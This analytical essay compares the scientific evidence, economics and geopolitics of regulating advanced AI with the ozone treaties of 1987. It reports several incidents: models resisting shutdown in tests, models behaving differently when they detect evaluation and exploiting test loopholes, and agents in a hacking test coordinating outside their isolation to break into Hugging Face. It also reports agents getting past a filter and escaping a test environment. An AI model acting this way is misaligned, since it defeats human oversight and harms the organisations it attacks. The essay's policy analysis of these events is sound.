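Looking at more treaties partly reduces the risk of drawing the wrong lesson from ozone, and Finke's survey of how states leave agreements gives an example. No state has ever withdrawn from the Vienna Convention or the Montreal Protocol, which allow withdrawal after four years. The Paris Agreement on climate change has almost the same exit clause, with a three-year wait, and the United States has used it twice. Someone who studied only the ozone treaties might conclude that states stayed in because the clause was well designed.

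## How the evidence on AI risk compares with the ozone evidence of 1987

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol without proof that CFCs had thinned the ozone layer, but they had a good deal of other evidence. The table compares that evidence with the evidence on severe AI risks, which is weaker on all five points.

| Evidence | Ozone, September 1987 | AI, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Causal mechanism | One agreed chain of reactions, though not yet for the Antarctic hole | Several proposed routes to harm, some partly observed in tests |
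| Quantity that tracks the danger | Chlorine in the stratosphere | None agreed |
| Forecasts | Percentage of ozone lost for given CFC emissions | Mostly dates when AI will reach some level of ability |
| Independent measurement | Ground stations, satellites and laboratories in several countries | Limited, because developers control most access |
| Effect on people | Estimated extra skin cancers for each 1% of ozone lost | Documented for some present harms, unknown for the most severe |

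### Several routes to harm

A tonne of CFC-12 does the same damage to the ozone layer whoever releases it, but AI risk has no single mechanism. Grey and Segerie divide the risks by cause. People may use AI to do harm, AI systems may pursue goals that their developers did not intend, or AI may spread through the economy and politics in ways that hurt people even if no single system misbehaves. Many of the more than 1,600 risks that researchers have catalogued do not fit neatly into any one category. Because the causes differ, evidence for one kind of risk does little to support another, so evidence that a model can write malware, for example, is no reason to think it will resist being switched off.

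Cyberattacks are the closest to the ozone case in this respect, because the mechanism is easy to follow. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes how Anthropic, an American AI company, tested its Mythos model on widely used software. The model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anyone who knew of the flaw could have crashed a machine by sending it two malformed packets of data. An attacker with such a model could find flaws that defenders don't know about and use them to break into systems.

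Defenders can also use the same model. The makers of the Firefox browser fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, and with the help of advanced models they fixed 423 in April 2026. Better bug-finding could lead to more break-ins or fewer, depending on whether attackers or defenders act faster. By contrast, the forecast for CFCs alone always showed a loss of ozone.

The mechanism is least clear for loss of control. In laboratory tests, AI systems have broken their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. But the first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) acknowledged that researchers cannot explain in terms people can understand how these systems reach their decisions. Molina and Rowland could write out each step of their theory as a chemical reaction whose rate other chemists could measure. Nobody can yet trace in measurable steps how training leads a model to resist shutdown.

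### What the tests measure

The best-known measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks a system can complete. METR, an American organisation that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and runs AI models on the same tasks. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this "time horizon" at 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for its later Claude Opus 4.5.

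METR has been open about the limits of these figures. In March 2026 a correction lowered its results for recent models by up to 20 per cent. In May it added an early version of Mythos, with a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. METR's test therefore becomes unreliable for the most capable systems, which worry people most, whereas the Dobson instrument at Halley could record 200 units as well as 300 and so still worked when the ozone collapsed.

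The result also depends on how often the system has to succeed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. METR's January figure for Claude Opus 4.5 is roughly ten times as long, mainly because it allows the system to fail half the time. Which figure matters depends on the harm. The shorter one is more relevant where software must nearly always work, as in a hospital, and the longer one where a single success is enough, as for a criminal who can attack a thousand companies.

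Cyber evaluations come closer to measuring a danger. In CyberGym, for example, AI agents try to reproduce known vulnerabilities in real software. The best success rate on its 1,507 tasks rose from 22.6 per cent to 83.1 per cent in about a year, according to the United Nations panel. But people have already found these flaws, and nobody defends the software during the test, so a government cannot tell from a high score how many real attacks to expect.

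Other tests look for misbehaviour, such as lying to evaluators. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and exploit loopholes in the test. A clean result could therefore mean that the model is safe, or that it behaves differently when it detects a test. No ozone instrument had this weakness. Farman worried that his instrument had drifted, but the drift would have been unrelated to the amount of ozone overhead, whereas the most capable AI systems may be the hardest to measure accurately.

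Outsiders also have a harder time checking the evidence on AI risk than they did the ozone evidence. The United Nations panel found that AI companies largely design their own safety evaluations, and that government experts mainly see the test data that companies choose to share. DuPont had its own ozone model, but it was one of six in the international assessment, and scientists could measure CFC-11 in the air without DuPont's permission.

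### The missing equivalent of chlorine loading

Scientists measure the danger from CFCs by chlorine loading, the total amount of ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere. They can count every source in the same units and calculate how the total responds to production, and known chemistry connects that total to ozone loss. Officials could therefore work out how large a cut would stop CFCs accumulating, even while scientists disputed how much ozone would disappear.

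The length of the tasks an AI system can complete does not measure how dangerous the system is, because task length rises with useful ability as well as dangerous ability. A system that can do a week of programming could write a hospital's records software or a piece of malware.

Computing power looks more promising because companies can measure it and governments could limit it, but the danger associated with a given amount keeps changing. A tonne of CFC-11 destroyed as much ozone in 1987 as in 1974, while developers learn every year to get more out of the same amount of computing. Bengio and colleagues add that improvements increasingly come from work done after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power for each answer. A limit on training alone would not cover those improvements.

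A third possibility is to count the harm directly, but two existing counts disagree too much to be useful. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) uses OECD data to show that recorded AI incidents rose from about 400 in 2019 to over 7,900 in 2024. The AI Incident Database contained just over 1,000 incidents in all when Grey and Segerie cited it in 2025.

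These counts also weight a biased hiring tool the same as a break-in at a power company. The Montreal negotiators had the same problem with their eight chemicals and solved it by weighting each one by the ozone it destroyed. There are no agreed weights for AI incidents. Far more people also use AI now than in 2019, so the number of incidents would have risen even if AI had become no more dangerous to each user.

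### Effects on people

The evidence on AI is stronger than the ozone evidence was in one respect. The United Nations panel can point to existing victims of AI misuse, while nobody in 1987 could attribute a particular person's skin cancer to CFCs. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of child sexual abuse in 2025. In court cases, families allege that chatbots' bad responses to suicidal users contributed to those users' deaths.

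Governments can regulate these harms on ordinary evidence, without a forecast. But these harms are poor evidence for the catastrophes that most advocates of an AI treaty have in mind, because the causes are so different. For example, better controls on chatbots for teenagers would do little to stop an AI-assisted attack on a power grid.

For other effects, researchers have not established how much harm a given amount of AI causes. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found that employment fell by roughly 15 per cent in relative terms among Americans aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) found almost no effect in Danish data. The difference may come from labour laws or from how each team defined exposure. For ozone, by contrast, EPA had estimated how many extra skin cancers would follow from each 1 per cent of ozone lost. The estimate was rough, but economists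 could use it to turn a forecast of ozone loss into a number of patients.

The panel could not reach a confident conclusion about biological weapons. It reports that AI is reducing how much expertise people need to make dangerous organisms, but that the extent of the risk and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic remain poorly understood.

### Forecasts of arrival and forecasts of harm

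Most of the numerical forecasts published in 2026 concern when AI will reach a certain level of ability. They vary widely:

| Source | Event | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, a forecasting site (July 2026) | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, forecasters with strong records | Artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 2047 |
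| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | AGI | 2050 |

The last two rows come from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). They assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80 per cent likely. The institute also defined AGI strictly, as AI that outperforms all but the best tenth of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Part of the gap between 2028 and 2050 therefore comes from different definitions of AGI.

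The six groups of modellers in the 1986 ozone assessment were much closer together than AI forecasters are, forecasting losses of 5 to 9 per cent. Because they had all answered the same question, the remaining differences could show where their models differed. AI forecasters have no common model to compare in this way. Agreement does not guarantee accuracy, since all six groups missed the ozone hole. The Forecasting Research Institute has said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

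Extending a measured trend still leaves a wide range of forecasts. The United Nations panel cites research showing that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months. At the slower rate, a system that can complete 16-hour tasks today would complete tasks of about 170 hours in two years, or a month of full-time work. At the faster rate, it would complete tasks of 1,024 hours, or about six months of work. These forecasts differ by a factor of six after two years. In EPA's forecasts, ozone loss under the lowest and highest rates of growth in CFC use took more than forty years to differ by that much.

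None of these is a forecast of harm. They are more like predictions of when CFC production will reach two million tonnes than of how many people will get cancer as a result. Someone could be certain that AGI will arrive in 2032 without knowing whether it will hurt anyone.

Economists have at least tried to separate the two questions. The panel cites an exercise in which economists, AI researchers and other forecasters estimated how much AI would add to American productivity growth. The median was about 1.2 percentage points a year by 2030, and between 1.9 and 2.0 if AI progressed rapidly. Most of the disagreement was about how AI would affect the economy at a given rate of progress, rather than about what AI would be able to do.

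Ministers in 1987 had a table of predicted ozone losses, but nothing comparable exists for catastrophic harm from AI. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress could plausibly slow, continue or accelerate dramatically by 2030. They warn that catastrophic outcomes are possible but attach no probability to them.

### The new scientific assessments

Governments now have two international assessments of AI. They commissioned the *International AI Safety Report* after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026, and nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations advised on it. The report covers only risks from the most capable general-purpose systems.

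The United Nations panel is newer and has a wider scope. The General Assembly established it in 2025 to assess AI's opportunities as well as its risks, but excluded military uses. Its 40 members come from every region and serve in a personal capacity. According to a United Nations (2026) press release, the preliminary report of 1 July was the panel's first, and a comprehensive report will follow in 2027.

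UN News' *'The science is here'* (2026) took its headline from the Secretary-General's welcome for the panel's report, but the phrase is generous when the report is compared with the ozone evidence. *Atmospheric Ozone 1985* gave negotiators nearly 1,100 pages by some 150 scientists on a single problem. The panel's report has fewer than 50 pages before its references, on topics ranging from loss of control to crop forecasting and bad medical translations into Tigrinya. This breadth helps a government decide what to worry about, but is less useful for deciding how strict a limit should be.

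The ozone assessors also produced new evidence by having several groups run the same calculation. The AI panel has so far summarised other people's work, and its chart of AI progress comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation. To do the same for AI, several teams, some of them from outside the AI companies, would run the same safety tests on the same models and publish where their results differed. They would need access to the models that companies do not now have to give.

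The two AI assessments are also only partly independent of each other. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs one and co-chairs the other, and the panel repeatedly cites the earlier report. Ozone science had a similar overlap, since Robert Watson chaired both the international assessment and the Ozone Trends Panel, but anyone who distrusted him could check the ground station readings.

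The scientists' main message is also weaker. In the United Nations press release, Bengio says that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. Molina and Rowland predicted a particular loss of ozone if people went on releasing CFCs. The lack of a guarantee can be a good reason for caution, especially when companies are rapidly making the product more powerful, but it gives negotiators no figure to work from.

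The panel may be more useful politically than scientifically in its first years. Its members include scientists from the United States and China, where companies develop almost all the leading models. European officials found it hard to dismiss an ozone assessment that their own Commission had sponsored.

### The Hugging Face break-in

Ten days after the panel published its report, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking ability. METR (August 2026) investigated independently and reported that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

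This can reasonably be compared with the ozone hole, because it was a large real-world event that the people responsible had not expected, and it showed that one of their safety assumptions was wrong. The ozone modellers had varied every reaction they knew about but missed the ones on polar clouds. Someone who tested each OpenAI agent separately could similarly have missed what hundreds of them would do together. The United Nations panel had just written that tests of single agents cannot detect the risks that emerge among many. So researchers had foreseen at least the type of problem, which nobody had done for the ozone hole.

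The meaning of the break-in is also open to dispute. METR thought the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the test's scoring worked, and less an attempt to steal the answers. That still leaves at least three explanations, which have different implications for policy:

- **A problem with training.** Developers reward systems for high scores, so the systems learn to break rules that stand in the way. More capable systems would then do more damage.
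- **A problem with containment.** OpenAI failed to isolate the agents properly, and better engineering would fix it.
- **A result of the test.** The agents were there to hack, so the episode reveals little about how they would behave in ordinary use.

Only the first explanation gives governments a strong reason to limit the development of more capable models. Later events help a little in choosing between the explanations. At the end of July, Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure that its models had breached three organisations during tests, so the problem was not limited to OpenAI. But Anthropic had set up those tests incorrectly, which fits the second explanation. According to the Press Trust of India (September 2026), an OpenAI agent got past an internet filter again on 20 September, this time during a training run, and queried an outside chatbot. This makes the third explanation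 less convincing but does not help decide between the first and second.

Researchers could distinguish between rival explanations of the rule-breaking by giving the same models harmless tasks with the same scoring, or by changing the scoring to see whether the rule-breaking stops. The McMurdo expeditions tested rival explanations of the ozone hole in a similar way.

The comparison fails in other ways. Farman had nearly thirty years of readings from one place, so he could show that ozone had fallen by a third. Nobody has a comparable record of how often earlier AI agents behaved this way under the same conditions, so researchers cannot say whether the behaviour is becoming more common. The ozone hole also returned every spring, and anyone with a suitable instrument could measure it, whereas an outside investigator of an AI incident depends on records that the company keeps.

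Most importantly, the ozone hole was itself a severe case of the harm that scientists had predicted, whereas the break-in, though a real crime against a company, was far smaller than the disasters people fear from AI. The break-in is good evidence that developers can lose control of their systems for several days, but much weaker evidence that they could lose control permanently. Companies and governments still reacted to it, just as American officials may have reacted to the ozone hole before anyone had explained it.

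### How much proof to require

Bengio and colleagues say governments face an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Writers on AI policy disagree about which mistake is worse.

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argue that if a policy commits governments heavily, the risks behind it should "meet a high evidentiary standard". They want researchers to establish AI's marginal risk, which is the danger it adds beyond that of older tools. They also want a plan, made in advance, that sets out which policies fit which circumstances. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) cites a related article that the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and others published in *Science* the same year.

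Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that requiring too much evidence before regulating makes that evidence harder to get. Companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and there is no record of an unprecedented disaster until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine times before it was destroyed on its tenth launch. Casper and his colleagues therefore want the first AI laws to make companies produce information, and list 15 objectives for such laws.

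They also warn that industries have long used calls for more evidence to delay regulation, and cite the ozone layer as one example. They point out that five of the 2024 article's seventeen authors had business ties that it did not disclose. A note added later said that some had unlisted affiliations but gave no details. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties do not make the argument wrong.

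The ozone record supports this warning only in part. CFC producers stressed uncertainty when it suited them, but the lowest forecast of ozone loss came from the US National Academy of Sciences, not from industry. Some people who wanted to wait had correctly understood the best available science, which turned out to be wrong.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. A law that requires companies to report test results commits a government to very little, so it should pass both Bommasani's test and Casper's. The ozone treaties began similarly, with information sharing, then moved to a partial cut and later a phase-out. The drawback of this gradual approach was that CFC emissions continued in the meantime.

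At least one step an AI company can take, publishing a model's weights, is similarly hard to undo. Once the weights (the numbers that make the model work) are public, anyone can copy them and remove the safeguards, and the company cannot take them back. The case for acting on incomplete evidence is therefore stronger for published weights than for a service its owner can switch off.

The harder dispute is over harm that nobody has observed. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said that regulation had to rest on empirical evidence. Members of Congress who opposed the bill had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. That objection would not have been sufficient under the lower standard that the US Clean Air Act set for ozone, which was harm that might "reasonably be anticipated".

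Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can meet even this standard for the most extreme risks. In their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024), as quoted by Casper and colleagues, they write that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from AGI is "not meaningful", because there are no past cases to calibrate the estimate against.

There were no past cases of an industry destroying the ozone layer either. Chemists could still forecast ozone loss because they had measured the individual reactions and could combine them. So a risk can be estimated without precedent if there is a tested mechanism to base the estimate on. There is not yet a tested mechanism for an AI catastrophe, so Narayanan and Kapoor are right about today's estimates, though they may not be right about estimates made ten years from now.

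This does not mean that governments should do nothing until then. By Thomas Moore's figures, the first cuts in CFCs were worth making if the forecast of ozone loss had more than a 1 per cent chance of being right. With AI, two officials could agree on the cost of a rule and the size of the disaster it might prevent, but one could put the chance of that disaster at 0.1 per cent and the other at 10 per cent. They would have no measurement to show that either estimate was wrong.

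## How the costs, producers and rivalries of AI compare with those of CFCs

Two officials who disagreed about the chance of an AI disaster would probably also disagree about the cost of limiting AI. The EPA could estimate the cost of CFC controls by adding up the cost of recycling equipment and new chemicals. The main cost of limiting AI would be the lost benefits, including medicines and software not yet developed. Governments also expect advanced AI to strengthen their armed forces, which nobody expected of refrigerants, so rivalry between states matters more for AI than it did for CFCs.

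### Few producers in a very large industry

AI development is at least as concentrated as CFC production was. Six companies signed a safety accord at the White House in September 2026. Five of them develop frontier models (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI), and the sixth, Nvidia, is the leading designer of AI chips. Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate progress and that the others will struggle to catch up. The chip supply is even more concentrated. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes most of the advanced chips that Nvidia and its competitors design, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest circuits.

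The United States also has a stronger position in AI than it had in CFCs, because American rules would cover the world's most advanced models. But if American developers stopped and others did not, this would remain true only briefly. Finke cites an estimate that China, the nearest competitor, is about seven months behind. At its present pace it would catch up in that time, though it might take longer if its developers are now learning from American models. EPA's forecasts suggested that acting alone on CFCs would also mainly gain time, but decades rather than months.

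Some AI rules would benefit the country that adopted them, whatever other countries did. If American companies kept their AI agents from breaking into American computers, Americans would be safer even if China changed nothing. The EPA calculated the value of CFC controls, but nobody has done the same for such AI rules.

AI is a much larger part of the economy than CFCs were. After their first-quarter results, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned a combined $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). PJ Media's *The AI 'Pause' Might Not Be What You Think it Is* (2026), an opinion column, puts AI investment in 2026 at $700 billion to $870 billion, up from about $450 billion in 2025. In 1985 dollars, $725 billion is about $240 billion, roughly eleven times what EPA expected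 the Montreal Protocol to cost the United States through 2075.

This comparison exaggerates the cost of a limit, because companies could still use their data centres to run existing models for customers. But many people besides the companies' owners have a stake in the industry's growth. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that investment in data centres has accelerated the American economy and lifted the stock market. A limit on AI could therefore shrink people's savings, which ministers did not have to worry about when they limited CFCs in 1987.

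### What would count as a substitute

A substitute for a restricted AI model would have to do most of the same useful work without the property that made the model dangerous. HFC-134a did this for refrigeration, since it kept food cold without the chlorine that made CFCs destroy ozone. Such a substitute is harder to make for AI because the danger often comes from the ability that customers are paying for.

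One candidate is a model trained with less computing power than the limit allows. Finke points out that better training data and algorithms would keep improving such models, so users would not be stuck with old products. The same improvements could eventually make a model below the limit as dangerous as the ones above it.

A model with a mathematical proof of safety would be a closer equivalent to HFC-134a. Finke describes a 2023 proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for making one. Researchers would identify and extract the algorithm a neural network had learned, and express the safety requirement as code that carries its own proof. A computer could then check the proof. Nobody has done this for a frontier model, and Finke discusses it as progress governments might wait for before lifting a limit.

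Some people treat a frontier model from a more careful company as the substitute, but other safety campaigners reject this. Shortly before Anthropic's stock market debut, Tegmark, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute signed a statement accusing the company of exploiting its reputation for safety to advance its commercial and political ambitions. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* reports the statement and is hostile to both sides. It says the signatories want to stop the race altogether, whoever is winning.

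Finke also cites the view that nobody should ever develop AI beyond certain levels of ability. If that is right, the most capable systems have no substitute, and people would have to do without them. Chemists in 1987 knew which molecules could replace CFCs, whereas AI researchers still disagree about whether a safe equivalent of these systems is possible.

### How forgone benefits change the break-even sum

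On Thomas Moore's figures, the break-even chance for the first CFC cuts was only about 1 per cent, because they cost so little compared with the harm. For AI, let *p* be the chance of a disaster without a limit, *H* the harm it would do, *r* the share of the risk that the limit removes, and *C* the cost of the limit, including forgone benefits. The limit is worth having on average if:

*p* > *C*/(*rH*)

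The two cases below are illustrations. Their assumptions are invented, except for the forecast that AI will add about 1.2 percentage points a year to American productivity growth, which is the median forecast given to the United Nations panel. National output is about $30 trillion, so each year of that extra growth raises annual output by a further $360 billion. In both cases, a disaster would cost Americans $100 trillion, a little more than three years of output, and the limit halves the risk.

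In Illustration A, every developer pauses once for six weeks, so all later gains arrive six weeks late. In Illustration B, governments halt AI progress for ten years and the country loses the whole gain during that time.

| Illustration | Output forgone over ten years | Break-even chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| A: six-week delay | $0.4 trillion | 0.8% |
| B: ten-year halt | $20 trillion | 40% |

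The halt costs nearly fifty times as much as the delay, so the disaster has to be nearly fifty times as likely to justify the halt. Illustration B probably overstates the cost, because people would keep finding new uses for existing models. A worse disaster would lower both thresholds. If the harm were ten times as large, the halt would be worthwhile above a 4 per cent chance.

The table makes the delay look better than it is, however, because six weeks is unlikely to halve the risk. If the delay removed only 1 per cent of the risk, the break-even chance would be about 42 per cent, slightly higher than for the halt. A low-cost measure can therefore be as hard to justify as an expensive, effective one if it does very little to reduce the risk.

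The size of the benefits given up also affects how long people want a limit to last. Finke notes that most proposals to restrict AI expect the restrictions to end eventually, because their supporters hope to enjoy the technology later. The ozone negotiators did not need to plan for the return of CFCs.

### What rivalry does to the payoffs

These sums don't account for other countries. A government that holds back a technology with military and economic uses may fall behind one that does not. President Trump gave this reason for refusing to slow down, according to Israel National News' *Tech giants sign AI safety agreement backed by Trump*. "Whoever wins SI is going to win," he said. SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI.

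The usual reply is that if people lost control of an AI system, the country that built it would suffer along with everyone else. Whether that prospect is enough to stop a race depends on how likely leaders think a loss of control is. Suppose two rival states each decide whether to race or hold back. A state that races alone gains 10 and its rival loses 10. Each state that races also creates a chance of a disaster in which both states would lose 100. The table gives the average results for two invented values of that chance.

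| Chance of disaster from each racing state | Both hold back | Only one races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 each | Racer +8, other −12 | −4 each |
| 20% | 0 each | Racer −10, other −30 | −40 each |

At 2 per cent, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if neither had raced. At 20 per cent, each does better by holding back, even if its rival races. The threshold is 10 per cent, where the expected harm to the racer equals its advantage. Below it, leaders who accept that a disaster would hurt them too can still choose to race. To hold back, they would need an agreement and a way to check that the other side was keeping it.

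American and European CFC producers were also rivals, but they competed for sales, and giving up CFCs did not make a country easier to attack. Negotiators could settle much of the dispute by deciding how to count each tonne of CFCs.

Nuclear weapons offer a closer comparison than CFCs for the rivalry over AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. One of them models a technology race and finds that closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. It also finds that investing in safety can increase the risk by encouraging developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

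Hatz also reports an argument about the Baruch Plan, an American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. According to this argument, the later treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons became possible only when each superpower could badly hurt the other and both saw an interest in limiting the number of nuclear states. Chinese commentary has already raised the same objection to slowing AI as the Soviet Union raised to the plan. Alberto quotes the state-run *Global Times*, which described an American proposal to slow down as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony in cutting-edge technology".

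A limit that froze AI where it stood in 2026 would preserve the American lead, and China could object to it on that ground. When developing countries raised a similar objection to limits on CFCs, the Montreal negotiators gave them ten extra years to comply. A comparable delay for China would let it overtake the United States, so negotiators could not offer it the same concession.

Rivalry also affects how easily states should be able to leave a treaty. Finke suggests four months' notice, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If an outsider acquired enough chips to catch up, members could leave in time to stay ahead. The Montreal Protocol requires a year's notice. Finke's shorter period might persuade more states to join, but it would also let a member leave quickly after preparing in secret.

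### Chip controls and the ozone trade ban

The United States already restricts trade in advanced chips, the most important input to AI. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres abroad. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, though companies based in the United States are exempt.

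The American controls resemble the protocol's ban on trade with non-parties, but China cannot escape them by accepting limits on AI, whereas countries outside the protocol could escape the ban by cutting CFCs. The controls may therefore slow China down without giving it a reason to join a treaty.

Export controls also give China a reason to make its own chips. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China had placed few orders for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip it may buy under licence, while it tried to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The World Internet Conference, a body based in China, argues that such controls have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them.

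Hatz describes "Chips for Peace", a proposal that would follow the ozone model more closely. Member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely and restrict supplies to states that stayed outside. Pax Silica, an existing group of American allies, has taken up only part of this. Business Today's *Nvidia chip row effect?* reports that its members agreed in November to strengthen safeguards against the theft and illicit transfer of sensitive AI technology. The agreement protects their supply chain but does not limit the AI they develop themselves.

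### Companies that ask for rules

American CFC producers publicly backed international limits in September 1986. Forty years later, leading American AI companies also asked for regulation. Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that OpenAI had called for binding national regulation on 9 September 2026. Three days later Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier".

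Amodei argued that AI was improving faster than developers were learning to control it, chiefly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reports that he promised to give outside evaluators the same access to Anthropic's models as employees have, and that OpenAI's Sam Altman made the same promise. Amodei also wanted American frontier developers to be regulated and, until then, to cooperate voluntarily under a legal waiver. International coordination, including with China, would follow.

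On 30 November Amodei published a second part with five principles for legislation. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile column, summarises several of them. Developers would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model before training it, and the government could block both its release and its use inside the company. The law would also limit how fast AI systems could improve AI. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment.

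OpenAI has given up more visible business. In September it halted training and testing of its most advanced models after one escaped its test environment. It also decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed its safety requirements.

Before the protocol, DuPont had offered only to stop expanding. The AI companies have paused their own work without being legally required to, but they have offered only to slow down and not to leave the business. Unlike DuPont, a company that gave up frontier AI could not expect to sell its customers a replacement.

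Critics suspect AI companies of wanting rules that keep competitors out. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it hoped to turn regulation to its advantage. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he warned in August 2026 that testing models before release would create long queues and let China win.

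The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the economic argument in more detail, saying that only rich companies could afford the new obligations, so start-ups would fail. It reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. It also questions the independence of METR, which says it takes no money from AI companies but receives some from Open Philanthropy. The foundation's co-founder now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president.

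Evaluations costing $200 million a year would ruin most start-ups but hardly affect Anthropic, which went public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. But a company that can afford to train a frontier model already spends heavily on computing. The rules would mainly keep out small competitors if the law also covered models well below the frontier, so the strength of the cartel charge depends largely on where legislators set the threshold.

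The Tribune's *Is Amodei’s call for an AI pause self-serving* raises the different suspicion that the companies want to head off stricter government regulation as California and other states pass laws. It also asks who would choose the supposedly independent evaluators, and whether an agreement between companies to slow down would break American competition law. A government waiver could solve the legal problem, but officials would then have to make sure the companies did not also agree on prices.

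The companies' public statements do not show what motivates them. Amodei wrote that regulation would reach "even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily". A company might want that because it worried about safety or because it feared losing customers while it paused. Actions that could hurt a company's own business are better evidence. His September essay appeared when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and commentators thought it might lower the price or delay the sale, which makes marketing a less likely motive. OpenAI's decision to withhold a finished model is even harder to explain as an attempt to hurt competitors, although the company may also have feared lawsuits.

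A rule can be useful whatever its supporters' motives, just as the American CFC producers' support for a treaty was useful whatever their reasons for giving it. The danger is in letting companies write the rule's details.

### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, commits the six companies to four kinds of oversight. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists them:

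- internal controls that monitor models during training and use
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the company's board that receives their reports

The accord is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". AP notes that the companies were already taking some of the steps in it or had promised to. Arnold & Porter thinks the accord could still gain some legal force, for example if customers write its standards into contracts or regulators treat a broken promise as deceptive. The accord says that every company training and deploying frontier models should follow it, and that governments may later turn its steps into law.

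After a meeting on 3 December, the White House said that the signatories would form the internal teams and hire external auditors by the end of the year, and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees meet by that date, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. None of these commitments limits how powerful a model a company may train.

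The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo suggests that one trigger for a warning would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in the other country. He says both governments would first have to make their own companies report such incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant a warning. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that the September results might be close to the most that was possible given the two countries' relationship. China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up, which makes it harder for them to agree on restraint.

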